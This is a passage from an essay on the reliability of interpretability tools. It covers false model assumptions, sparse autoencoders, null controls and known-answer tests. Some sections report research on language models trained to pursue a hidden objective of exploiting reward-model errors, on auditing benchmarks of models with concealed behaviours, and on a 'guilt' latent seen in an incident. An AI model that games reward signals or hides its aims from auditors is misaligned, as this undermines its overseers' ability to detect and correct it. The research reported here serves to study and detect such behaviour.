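All five of these assumptions fail in some networks, so a researcher who accepted only tools with true assumptions would have none left. Scientists in other fields have long faced the same problem. The statistician George Box first wrote that "all models are wrong" in 1976, according to the Swiss university EPFL. He advised scientists to look for what is importantly wrong, and not to worry about mice "when there are tigers abroad". He later added that some wrong models are useful. One example was the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as points that don't attract one another. No real gas obeys it exactly, but for air at everyday pressures the error is far below 1 per cent.

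It is hard to tell which false assumptions are serious enough to spoil a finding. The philosopher of biology William Wimsatt argued in *False Models as Means to Truer Theories* (1987) that this depends on how a model is false. Some models hold only locally, some idealise, some leave out a cause, and some describe things that don't exist. Wimsatt thought researchers learn most from idealisations and from models that leave something out, provided they can trace the errors to a particular part of the model, and learn little from models that are wrong throughout.

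Wimsatt's main case is the mapping of fruit-fly genes. Paired chromosomes sometimes swap segments, an event called a crossover, and this separates genes that would otherwise pass to the offspring together. Genes that lie further apart separate more often, so in 1913 Alfred Sturtevant used the frequencies to put the genes of one chromosome in order. But two crossovers between the same pair of genes cancel out, so the frequencies understate long distances. In 1919 J. B. S. Haldane calculated by how much, assuming that crossovers occur independently of one another:

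R = ½(1 − e^(−2D))

Here D is the distance between two genes, measured as the average number of crossovers between them, and R is how often they separate. At D = 0.2 the formula gives R = 0.165. In Hermann Muller's data, R stayed close to D until about 0.23, so there were fewer double crossovers than Haldane's assumption implied. Geneticists explained this by supposing that one crossover prevents others nearby. The formula leaves this effect out, and it departs noticeably from a straight line at about 0.05. Wimsatt could therefore use the difference between 0.05 and 0.23, which he put at 0.18 or 0.19, to estimate roughly how far the effect reaches.

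### Assumptions needed for a prediction and for evidence

Dethier gives an example in which the false assumption is essential. The Hardy–Weinberg model predicts how common each combination of two gene variants will be in the next generation. If the variants make up shares p and q of all copies of the gene, then p² of the offspring should have two copies of the first, q² two copies of the second, and 2pq one of each. The model assumes an infinite population, random mating and no natural selection. Biologists use it to test whether selection favours individuals with one of each variant, as it does with the sickle-cell variant where malaria is common. If selection does favour them, the model's assumption of no natural selection is false.

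If the sickle-cell variant makes up 10 per cent of copies of the gene, the model predicts that 18 per cent of people will have one sickle-cell copy and one ordinary copy. If malaria then kills a fifth of people with two ordinary copies, and anaemia kills four-fifths of those with two sickle-cell copies, people with one of each will make up 22 per cent of the survivors. The gap between 18 and 22 per cent is the evidence for selection.

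Dethier, in *On the Role of Auxiliary Assumptions in the Production of Evidence*, says that Duhem did not distinguish the assumptions needed to derive a prediction from those needed for the result to count as evidence. To derive the figure of 18 per cent, a biologist has to assume an infinite population. To use the gap between the predicted and observed figures as evidence, the biologist needs to know only that a finite population, migration and so on couldn't easily produce a gap that large. The biologist can check this. In a sample of 100 people, chance alone typically shifts the figure by about 4 percentage points, so the gap would not count as evidence. In a sample of 10,000, chance shifts it by only about 0.4 points, so it is not a plausible explanation for the gap.

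Dethier also gives a formula for how far to trust a reading. Let h be the hypothesis, d the reading, and r the claim that the tool is reliable for this job:

P(h given d) = P(r) × P(h given d and r) + P(not r) × P(h)

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model represents guilt. A positive reading from a reliable sparse autoencoder (SAE) would raise this estimate to 80 per cent, while one from an unreliable SAE would leave it unchanged. If the SAE has a 50 per cent chance of being reliable here, the estimate after a positive reading should be 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45 per cent. If the researcher instead counted the SAE as reliable only when all its assumptions were true, the probability that it was reliable would often be zero. The reading would then not change the estimate at all, which is clearly too harsh.

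The formula assumes that an unreliable tool's readings carry no information, which Dethier admits is a simplification. This simplification is risky for SAEs because their failures follow patterns. When the "lion" latent has absorbed "begins with L", the latent for "begins with L" stays off every time the word "lion" appears, so collecting more texts about lions won't average the error away.

### What a method estimates when its assumptions are false

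Suppose that y is exactly x², but a researcher believes the relationship is a straight line and fits one to values of x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The usual method picks the line with the smallest average squared error. Its slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Both are 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line passes through the averages, which are ½ for x and ⅓ for y, so it is y = x − 1/6. Peng Ding's textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) uses this example, with random noise added, to show that the best line depends on where the data lie. The last row below adds a much narrower range.

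| Range of x in the data | Best line | Largest error in that range | Prediction at x = 2 (truth: 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | −x − 0.17 | 0.17 | −2.17 |
| −1 to 1 | 0.33 (flat) | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 to 1 | x − 0.17 | 0.17 | 1.83 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 1.9x − 0.90 | 0.002 | 2.90 |

Within a range of width w, the line is never off by more than w²/6. A researcher who works between 0 and 1 and can tolerate an error of 0.17 can therefore use the line even though it is false, but its prediction at x = 2 would be badly wrong. More data wouldn't help, since it would only estimate the wrong line more precisely.

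The econometrician Halbert White worked out the general case in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982). As the data grow, the estimate settles on a definite value even if the model is false, but that value may not be the one the researcher wanted. Statisticians call it the pseudo-true value. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, explains what it is for maximum likelihood, the method that chooses whichever parameter θ makes the data most probable. If g is the true distribution and f_θ is the model's, the method ends up minimising

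D = ∫ g(x) log[g(x) / f_θ(x)] dx

The estimate is the best fit within the model's class, meaning the distribution closest to the true one as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

Whether the best fit is good enough depends on the question. Suppose that waits for a bus are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 minutes, and a researcher fits an exponential distribution, in which short waits are the most common. Maximum likelihood matches the average, so the fitted model gives the correct average wait of 10 minutes, and someone who wanted only that figure would not notice that the model was wrong. But the model also implies that half of all waits are under 6.9 minutes, when the true figure is 10, and that 13.5 per cent exceed 20 minutes, when none do.

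An SAE also finds the best fit within its own class, so it always returns a dictionary of directions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, distinguish the quantity a researcher wanted from the quantity the method identified. Researchers using SAEs often want the model's own concepts, but they get a dictionary that scores well on reconstruction and sparsity. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as going beyond what the method had shown. Joshi and colleagues note that this may partly reflect loose vocabulary, since words like "encodes" have no settled meaning in the field.

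Researchers can catch some of these errors by fitting the model separately to different parts of the data and comparing the results. If the true relationship is a straight line, the best line is the same wherever the data fall. In the table the slope is −1, 0, 1 or 1.9, depending on the range. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) defines a misspecified model by this dependence. The check works poorly on a narrow range, because almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Researchers can do the same with SAEs by training them on different kinds of text. For example, the missing refusal latent appeared only after training on chat-formatted text. But latents also vary with the random seed, so the change has to be larger than a new seed alone would cause.

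Researchers can sometimes check directly which results hold up without a doubtful assumption. In *Models as Approximations, Part I*, Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014) fitted a linear model of homelessness to 505 census tracts in Los Angeles. They calculated each slope's standard error, a measure of its uncertainty, first with the usual formula, which assumes that the linear model is correct, and then from 100,000 random resamples of the tracts, which doesn't require that assumption. A slope usually counts as statistically significant if it is more than about twice its standard error. With resampling, the ratio of slope to standard error fell from 2.8 to 1.6 for the share of industrial property, so that slope was no longer significant. For the share of vacant property, the ratio fell from 5.1 to 3.3, so that slope remained significant as a description of the best-fitting linear model.

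### Reading seven days along one direction

Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. In a simple version, the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0) and each later day 51.4 degrees further round. A researcher who assumes that every concept is a single direction finds the direction for Monday and measures each day's position along it. That position is the cosine of the day's angle from Monday.

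| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

Any threshold between 0.62 and 1 correctly separates Monday from every other day, even though the assumption is false. But Tuesday and Sunday have the same reading, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday, so the researcher can't tell the days in each pair apart. Joshi and colleagues call this kind of direction a "valid but lossy projection" of a representation with more dimensions.

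Even the Monday result depends on there being only seven days. If a network placed all 365 days of the year on the same circle, the days on either side of 1 January would have a value of 0.9999 along the direction for 1 January, and a little noise would be enough to confuse them with it.

An SAE could have one latent for each day of the week. If the encoder computes ReLU(2.66 × (x·d − 0.62)), where d is the day's direction, each latent is about 1 on its own day and 0 on the other six. As in the earlier example of the twelve months, the SAE reconstructs every day perfectly, apart from rounding, but its readings don't show that the days lie on a circle, because those for Monday and Tuesday differ by as much as those for Monday and Thursday.

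The dictionary still contains the circle. Taking the dot product of Monday's direction with each of the others gives the numbers in the table again, and doing this for every pair shows that each day has two nearest neighbours. Someone who suspects a circle can reconstruct it from these angles, but would not see it from the list of latents and their labels alone.

So the finding that the network distinguishes Monday still holds, but the finding that it stores seven unrelated items is wrong. A third claim, that the network moves three days ahead by adding a fixed vector, fails in a different way. The vector that takes Monday to Thursday is (−1.90, 0.43). Adding it to Tuesday should give Friday, but the result is 1.76 from the centre, well outside the circle, and the nearest day is Thursday.

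The "guilt" latent in Mythos Preview raises the same problem, except that nobody knows the shape of the underlying representation. Neighbouring concepts, such as regret or embarrassment, may also activate the latent. Even so, the reading could show that the model treated emptying the files differently from an ordinary edit. To show that the model represented guilt specifically, someone would first have to measure how the latent responds to the neighbouring concepts. Anthropic's concern about training requires a claim between these two, that the model represented its action as wrong, even if it didn't represent guilt specifically.

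### A harmless failure and a harmful one

Statisticians have studied the consequences of false assumptions in great detail. The t-test, for example, checks whether the average of some measurements differs from a given value. It assumes that the measurements follow a normal distribution, which real measurements seldom do. For 25 measurements from a mildly lopsided distribution, with a skewness of 0.5 (a normal distribution has 0 and an exponential one has 2), a standard approximation gives a false alarm rate of about 3.3 per cent in one direction and 1.7 per cent in the other, instead of the intended 2.5 per cent in each. The total is still about 5 per cent. The false assumption is therefore harmless to a researcher who wants to know whether the average differs at all, but matters a little to one who cares about only one direction.

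Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson reported a much more harmful case in *Cluster Failure* (2016). Functional MRI brain scans record activity in many thousands of small cubes called voxels. Researchers often look for clusters of neighbouring active voxels that are too large to be due to chance. The size threshold depends on how strongly noise correlates between nearby voxels. Popular software assumed that this correlation falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. In real scans it falls more slowly, so chance produces bigger clusters than that assumption implies.

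Eklund and colleagues analysed brain scans of 499 healthy people at rest as if they had been doing a task. They drew random groups from these people and ran almost three million group analyses with the three most common software packages. Since there was no task, no more than 5 per cent of analyses should have found an effect anywhere in the brain. In the worst cases, 70 per cent of the cluster analyses found one. False positives were much more common with a lenient threshold for including voxels in a cluster (p = 0.01) than with a stricter one (p = 0.001).

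On the same scans, the same packages generally kept false alarms below 5 per cent when they tested voxels one at a time. The false assumption spoiled findings based on cluster size but not these, because single-voxel tests depend on how noise correlates over very short distances, where the assumed curve was close enough. Cluster sizes depend on correlations over longer distances.

The paper originally said that its results called into question some 40,000 studies, which was roughly the entire literature on functional MRI, including studies that had never used cluster tests. Nichols later estimated that about 3,500 papers had used cluster tests with the lenient threshold. The journal published a correction that replaced "some 40,000" with "a number of" and limited the concern about interpretation to weakly significant results. Nichols also estimated that some 13,000 papers had made no correction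 for testing so many voxels, the mistake that a well-known scan of a dead salmon was meant to expose. Findings in the affected papers still had to be judged separately, because a cluster far above the threshold could survive a proper analysis, while one just above it probably would not.

### Interventions that push a network outside its normal range

Adding the Monday-to-Thursday vector to Tuesday produced an activation unlike any the network would compute for a real day. *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem in general. Researchers who change an activation to see what it does usually assume that the changed activation is realistic, but some experiments have multiplied a feature's strength by as much as 15.

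Unrealistic activations are hard to avoid. Suppose a network's natural activations for some category fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, and a researcher builds a new activation from the first number of (1, 0) and the second number of (0, 1). The result, (1, 1), lies 1.41 from the origin, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that, for almost any shape, enough swaps will produce a point outside it. They also tested three common methods on real models, one of which replaces activations with an SAE's reconstructions. In all three, the altered activations differed from natural ones more than natural ones differed from each other.

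Some of these departures are harmless. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, adding a change v to the input leaves the output the same when Wv = 0. Such a change can't spoil a claim about what the layer as a whole does. It can still spoil a claim about how individual weights contribute, because it changes the products of weights and inputs, even though those changes cancel in the sum.

To show a harmful case, Grant and colleagues built a tiny circuit that sorts inputs into class A and class B. It has three hidden units and outputs A if their total is above zero. Each class contains two kinds of input. The researchers took the average activation for A, subtracted the average for B, and added the difference to the activations for B.

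| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| A, second kind | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, either kind | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first kind, after the change | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second kind, after the change | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The change turned both kinds of B into A, but for the first kind it worked through unit 3, which is inactive on every natural input. Anyone who saw only the circuit's answers would think the experiment had shown how the circuit recognises A, when part of the effect came through a route the circuit never uses on natural inputs.

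An altered activation can also have the intended effect in one context and an unintended effect in another. Grant and colleagues extended the circuit with a third class, C, and a number that represents context. With the context at 0.5, the altered B input is classed as A, as the researcher intended. At 0.9 it is classed as C, although no natural input would be. A researcher who tested only the first context would miss this error. Grant and colleagues recommend reporting how far interventions move activations outside the natural range, and repeating the interventions in different contexts.

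Another remedy is to pull altered activations back towards natural ones. In the small circuit, moving them to the nearest point between the two kinds of A makes the effect disappear. Grant and colleagues take this as confirmation that the effect came from leaving the natural range. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the nearest point is halfway between the two kinds of A, and a mixture of two natural activations may not be natural itself. The circuit also gives that point a total of zero, so it wouldn't count as A anyway.

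Grant and colleagues had more success with a training penalty that keeps altered activations close to the average of natural ones with the same intended meaning. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty brought the activations closer to natural ones without making the intervention less accurate. In an artificial task, interventions that strayed further from natural activations did worse when applied to new classes. Grant and colleagues say that staying close lowers the risk of using a hidden route but does not eliminate it. They have no general method for telling harmful departures from harmless ones, and they say that whether a departure is harmful depends on what the researcher is claiming.

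### Whether a tool's picture has to be right

One response to these difficulties, which philosophers call instrumentalism, is to use a tool for its predictions without believing its description of the network. An instrumentalist can say that a latent predicts refusals and leave open whether the model has a direction for refusal. Neel Nanda and colleagues argued for a similar approach in 2025, under the name "pragmatic interpretability". They proposed that researchers choose measurable tasks where success would advance their real goal, and judge methods by their performance on those tasks.

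This is a reasonable position, and it doesn't require a tool to be right about everything. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a theory empirically adequate if all its claims about observable things are true. Bhakthavatsalam and Cartwright (2016) object that even this asks too much, since it includes things nobody will ever observe. They add that people accept theories for particular purposes. Geneticists have also found formulas useful when no mechanism lies behind them. In 1979 Joseph Felsenstein defended one such formula, for gene distances, partly because new discoveries about how crossovers happen couldn't make it obsolete.

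Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about other situations only if it rules out explanations that work on the test but fail elsewhere. They cite probes built on SAE latents that stopped working when the data changed, and edits to a model's knowledge that disappeared when someone rephrased the question. They argue that in safety-critical uses, people have to ask why a method works and when it will stop working.

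Wimsatt thinks history favours the realists, who want the picture to be right. The example is again the fruit fly. In 1919 William Castle attacked the theory that genes lie in a line, as too far removed from the data. The theory put some genes more than 50 map units apart (over short distances, one unit stands for a 1 per cent chance that two genes separate), yet no pair separated in more than 50 per cent of offspring. Castle proposed making distance proportional to the observed frequency of separation, and built a three-dimensional model from wires cut to those lengths. Muller applied the same method to six genes. The resulting model predicted that the outermost pair would separate 49.3 per cent of the time, but the observed rate was 41.6 per cent. Bending the model to correct this made the shorter distances wrong. The linear theory explained the discrepancy by double crossovers, and from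 1934 geneticists could check the order of the genes against bands visible on giant chromosomes.

I'd put it less strongly than Wimsatt does.

Castle's model failed on existing data, so an instrumentalist could have rejected it too. Castle was hardly a pure instrumentalist himself, as he had suggested two physical mechanisms of his own. The linear theory gave Muller a reason to expect the failure at long distances in particular. That theory wasn't entirely right either. The genes were in the predicted order, but map distances were not proportional to distances along the chromosome.

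Realists can therefore accept a picture that is not completely true. It can be enough to know what makes a tool fail and by how much, as with the pendulum formula. Researchers who have no theory of a tool's errors can test it over a wide range of cases and trust it on similar ones. Dethier compares this to expecting the next swan on a familiar pond to be white, which takes much less background knowledge than concluding that all swans are white.

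How much a safety team needs to know depends on how it uses the tool. If it uses a "guilt" latent to choose which transcripts people should read, it can measure how often the flagged transcripts turn out to matter, and a false assumption about the latent mainly leads to wasted reading and some missed cases. If it wants to release a model because the latent stayed inactive throughout testing, it has to assume that the latent would become active in situations the tests didn't include. A good record on the tests can't establish this alone, just as a good fit between 0 and 1 couldn't justify the straight line's prediction at 2. The team also needs evidence about how the model stores the concept and whether it would store it the same way in those situations.

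## Testing a tool on systems with known answers and on random ones

Someone who doubts a thermometer can put it in melting ice and then in boiling water, where it should read 0 and 100 degrees. This check needs no theory of how liquids expand, but it doesn't show whether the readings in between are right. Researchers can check interpretability tools in a similar way, without first settling how networks store concepts.

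Researchers can test a tool on a system they already understand, often because they built it. They decide in advance what would count as finding the answer, have someone who doesn't know the answer use the tool, and count the hits and misses. They can also use a null control, a version of the system that lacks what they are looking for but is otherwise as similar as possible. They run the whole procedure on it, including the naming of latents, and count how often it still produces a finding.

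A tool needs both checks. Suppose a "guilt" latent is active in 80 per cent of the transcripts where researchers planted guilt and in 5 per cent of those where they didn't. The latent is then 16 times as likely to be active when guilt is present, so seeing it active should raise a researcher's estimate of the probability of guilt from 10 per cent to 64 per cent. If it were instead active in 40 per cent of the transcripts without guilt, the estimate should rise only to 18 per cent, even though the latent is still active in 80 per cent of the transcripts with guilt.

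People tend to conclude too much when a tool passes either check. Finding the known answers in a test system shows only that the tool works on similar systems. If the tool finds nothing in a random control, it responds to something the control removed, which may not be what the researcher meant to detect.

### A microprocessor treated as a brain

Neuroscientists don't know enough about how a brain works to check whether their methods give the right answer. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, therefore tried those methods on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. The chip ran the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, an early Atari games console. They used a simulation of all 3,510 of its transistors and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

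Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after losing part of its brain. Jonas and Kording applied this method by removing one transistor at a time and checking whether each game still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some transistors stopped only one game, because each does part of a simple job, such as adding two binary digits, and only that game needed that part. A researcher who followed the usual reasoning might wrongly conclude that one of them was a "Donkey Kong transistor", specialised for that game.

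Other methods also gave misleading or partly correct results. The activity of five transistors varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, though none is directly involved in setting brightness. Another method tests for influence between regions by checking whether activity in one helps predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the chip's registers affect its accumulator, which holds the results of calculations, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the other direction. A method that summarises all the transistors' activity in a few patterns detected the clock signal, but this reveals little about how the chip processes information.

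Jonas and Kording point out that the chip is easier to study than a brain in most respects, since it has one kind of transistor, behaves the same way every time and allows any experiment. They had complete data on it, so more data wouldn't have helped. A defender of the methods could still argue that they suit brains better than chips, and Jonas and Kording agree that people should be wary of generalising from one to the other. The study is weaker as a measurement, because it set no pass mark. Jonas and Kording judged that the results fell well short of what an engineering student would know.

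Their lesion experiment closely resembles setting an activation to zero in interpretability research. It suggests that such experiments can show that a component is necessary for a behaviour without showing what the component does.

### Tens of thousands of explanations for one small network

Researchers can also use a known answer to test whether a method's standard of success picks out a single explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as checking that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or checking for "first but not second" and "second but not first" and accepting either. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which was small enough for the researchers to list every candidate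 circuit.

They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85 perfect ones. They then looked for ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates and found about 536 per circuit on average, or 45,543 in all. Next they worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and searching for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps when researchers swap in values from other inputs. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, including some for each.

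As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, at least up to four gates. A language model is far larger than these networks but also does far more things, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to language models, but think that anyone who expects the problem to disappear should show why.

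Some of this ambiguity arises because researchers run too few experiments. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an even smaller example, in which a network copies its input X, which is 0 or 1, into two neurons, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. If a researcher removes B, the output is still correct, so A alone seems to explain it. If the researcher removes A instead, B alone seems to explain it. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because the two are equally simple. But setting A to 1 when X is 0 changes the output, which rules out the explanation based on B alone. The same experiment on B rules out A alone, leaving only the correct explanation, that the network uses both.

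In this case the researcher knew which experiment would separate the candidates. The 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed experiments of this kind, so better experiments don't always leave only one explanation. When several remain, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of just the one the method found first.

### Artificial activations with planted directions

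Nobody has a list of a language model's concepts to check an SAE against. But researchers can make artificial activations by choosing some directions and adding a few of them together at random strengths, so that the linear representation hypothesis is true by construction. If an SAE fails on this data, the hypothesis can't be the cause, which rules out one of the assumptions that, by Duhem's argument, could be responsible for a failed test.

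Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, planted 3,200 directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained four popular kinds of SAE. When all the directions were equally common, one kind, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of them, which shows that recovery was possible. The other three recovered almost none, although they explained about 67 per cent of the variation in the activations. BatchTopK, for example, came close to only 3 of the 3,200. The researchers then made some directions much rarer than others, as in real text. All four kinds now explained about 71 per cent of the variation, but TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, nearly all of them among the most common. A concept like guilt is presumably rare in training text, so an SAE may well miss it.

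In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) made their data more like language. They planted 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions and arranged many in families, so that a "golden retriever" direction, for example, could be active only when "dog" was. They scored how well each latent tracked its closest planted direction using F1, which penalises both misses and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect detector. The best SAEs reached about 0.88. Ordinary probes, which had the advantage of labelled examples, averaged 0.974. The SAEs therefore missed some information that was present in the activations in linear form.

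Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is the SAEs, not the linear representation hypothesis. That is right for their data, where the hypothesis is guaranteed to hold, but in a language model both could limit the results.

On real language models, researchers can score SAEs only indirectly, and these scores need testing too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked several scores from SAEBench, the standard set of tests for SAEs. To compute one of them, researchers train a classifier on biased data in which, for example, every doctor is a man. They then switch off the latents most associated with gender and measure how much of the bias disappears. Chanin applied an artificial version of this test to 35 trained SAEs and to a perfect one, built from the planted directions and their exact strengths. The perfect SAE scored lower than 11 of the trained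 ones.

A second score measures whether switching off a few latents damages a probe for one concept while sparing probes for related concepts. In its usual form, it did not correlate with the true quality of the SAEs. It did better on concepts that the SAEs were too small to include, where a good score should have been meaningless. On a real language model, some versions of this score fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. Chanin recommends abandoning both scores. The most reliable alternative trains probes on a handful of latents across 113 datasets, but even that had difficulty distinguishing SAEs of similar design. An SAE chosen for a slightly better result on one of these scores may have done better only by chance.

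### Models trained to keep a secret

To test whether their tools would expose a model's hidden aim, some safety researchers have trained models to have one. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, taught a language model about supposed errors in reward models, the networks that grade a chatbot's answers during training. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. The model went on to exploit others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which indicated that it had acquired a general aim of getting high grades from reward models.

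Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three could examine its internals and training data, and all three found the hidden aim using SAEs, trick prompts and searches of the data. The fourth could only talk to the model and did not find it.

| What the team could use | Teams | Teams that found the aim |
|---|---|---|
| The model's insides, its training data and conversation | 3 | 3 |
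| Conversation only | 1 | 0 |

This shows that an SAE can contribute to a successful audit, but not how much it adds. The three successful teams also had the training data, which may have been enough for them to succeed without the SAE. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and exactly one team was going to fail, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be the one without access.

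*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) compares tools more systematically. It consists of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as opposition to AI regulation, that direct questioning doesn't reveal. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Some tools that did well when tested alone did little to improve the agent's success. The agent did best with tools for questioning the model in many different ways without access to its internals, though tools that examine the internals sometimes helped. Testing a tool alone shows whether it finds the right evidence, but not whether the agent can work out what that evidence means.

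### From a dead salmon to random networks

In the best-known null control in brain science, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner in 2009, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. Standard analysis found voxels in the salmon whose activity appeared to follow the task, because it tested so many voxels. If a researcher tests 8,000 voxels and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in a thousand, about eight will pass even if none responds to the task. The remedy is to require stronger evidence from each voxel when testing many. Eklund and colleagues later used scans of resting people as a null control and exposed a different error.

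Interpretability had a similar episode in 2018, when Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly led an image classifier to its answer. They replaced the classifier's learned weights with random numbers, which destroyed everything it had learned. Some methods for making the maps still produced nearly the same ones. Those maps mostly traced edges in the picture, which look like a sensible explanation whatever the classifier is doing. Other methods passed the test.

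Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on Pythia language models, ranging from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. Another language model described what each latent responded to, and was scored on how well it could use the description to tell tokens that activated the latent from tokens that didn't. The scores were about the same for the trained and random versions of the largest model, but differed more for the smallest models.

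In a stricter control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's input with fresh random noise every time the token appeared, and the scores fell to near chance. This suggests why random networks do so well. A random network still turns the word "Tuesday" into much the same numbers each time, so an SAE can learn a latent for "Tuesday" and a language model can describe it correctly. Language consists of many items that each appear rarely, and a random network seems to preserve this structure.

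Unlike the dead salmon, which was not processing the photographs, a random network carries information about its input, and the SAE may describe that information accurately. The mistake is to take a high score as evidence that the model *learned* the concept. Heap and colleagues did find one difference that training makes. In trained models, latents in later layers respond to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts, while in random models they respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth.

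Korznikov and colleagues randomised parts of the SAE rather than the language model. In their main comparison, each direction in the dictionary had to stay close to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored close to ordinary ones on how well a language model could describe their latents (0.87 against 0.90), on detecting concepts with a single latent (0.69 against 0.72) and on changing one fact in a model's output without disturbing others (0.73 against 0.72).

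These results are less damning than they look, because the restricted directions could still change a lot during training. The dot product between each direction and its starting point, both scaled to length one, had to stay at or above 0.8. If the starting point is r and some concept has a direction c at right angles to it, the SAE can learn 0.8r + 0.6c, whose dot product with the concept's direction is 0.6. By comparison, two random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma 2 2B, the model used in the experiment, typically have a dot product of about 0.02.

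Korznikov and colleagues also tested SAEs whose directions were random and completely fixed, which makes a cleaner control. In one comparison these explained 58 per cent of the variation in activations, against 85 per cent for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, against about 0.73. But on detecting concepts with a single latent, they scored 0.70 in one comparison, the same as ordinary SAEs. With more than 70,000 latents to choose from, one will often match a concept by luck. That score therefore can't show that an SAE has learned anything, though the other two can show some learning. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves.

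### Explanations as estimates, with a worked test

As a general remedy, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they allowed, and how they measured errors. They would also report how much the answer varies with the data and the random seed, and test the explanation against explicit alternatives, such as the possibility that a random network of the same design would have given the same result.

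Suppose a researcher trains a probe on a language model's activations to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the probe classifies 76 per cent of 1,000 reviews correctly. Guessing would get 50 per cent right on average, with a standard error of 1.6 points. The probe's score is about 16 standard errors above that, which looks overwhelming.

Now the researcher makes 19 copies of the model with random weights, trains a probe on each in exactly the same way, and gets these scores:

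69, 70, 70, 71, 71, 71, 72, 72, 72, 73, 73, 73, 73, 74, 74, 75, 75, 76, 77

Two of the 19 do at least as well as the real model. The p-value is the share of all 20 networks, including the real one, that score at least as well as the real one:

p = (1 + 2) / (19 + 1) = 0.15

If training had made no difference, the real model would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. It would come in the top three 15 per cent of the time, so the result is unremarkable. The copies average about 73 per cent, so training has added about 3 points, not 26. If the real model had scored 80, it would have beaten every copy, and p would have been 1/20, or 0.05. That is the lowest value possible with 19 copies, so a researcher who wanted stronger evidence would need more copies.

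*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports tests of this kind that compared the language model BERT with 100 random copies. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, but the test couldn't distinguish BERT from its random copies at any layer. BERT may still represent sentiment. Even a random network gives words like "terrible" their own numbers, and a probe can predict sentiment fairly well by adding them up. Probes for parts of speech did better on BERT than on the random copies, but only in the middle layers.

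A third test concerned a claim that language models contain a map of the world. The researchers randomised the layers of a small Pythia model but kept its learned word vectors. A probe on those vectors alone explained about 45 per cent of the variation in places' latitude and longitude. Passing the vectors through the random layers lowered this to about 38 per cent by the last layer, and the trained layers did clearly better than the random ones. The trained layers therefore added to the map, but much of it was already in the word vectors.

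The choice of control determines what a researcher can learn. Comparing a trained model with one whose weights are all random shows whether training mattered at all. Keeping the trained word vectors and randomising only the later layers shows whether those layers added anything. Shuffling the labels shows whether the probe is just memorising its examples. Readers therefore can't tell what "better than random" means unless the paper specifies which control it used.

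### Why an unrestricted map fits any network

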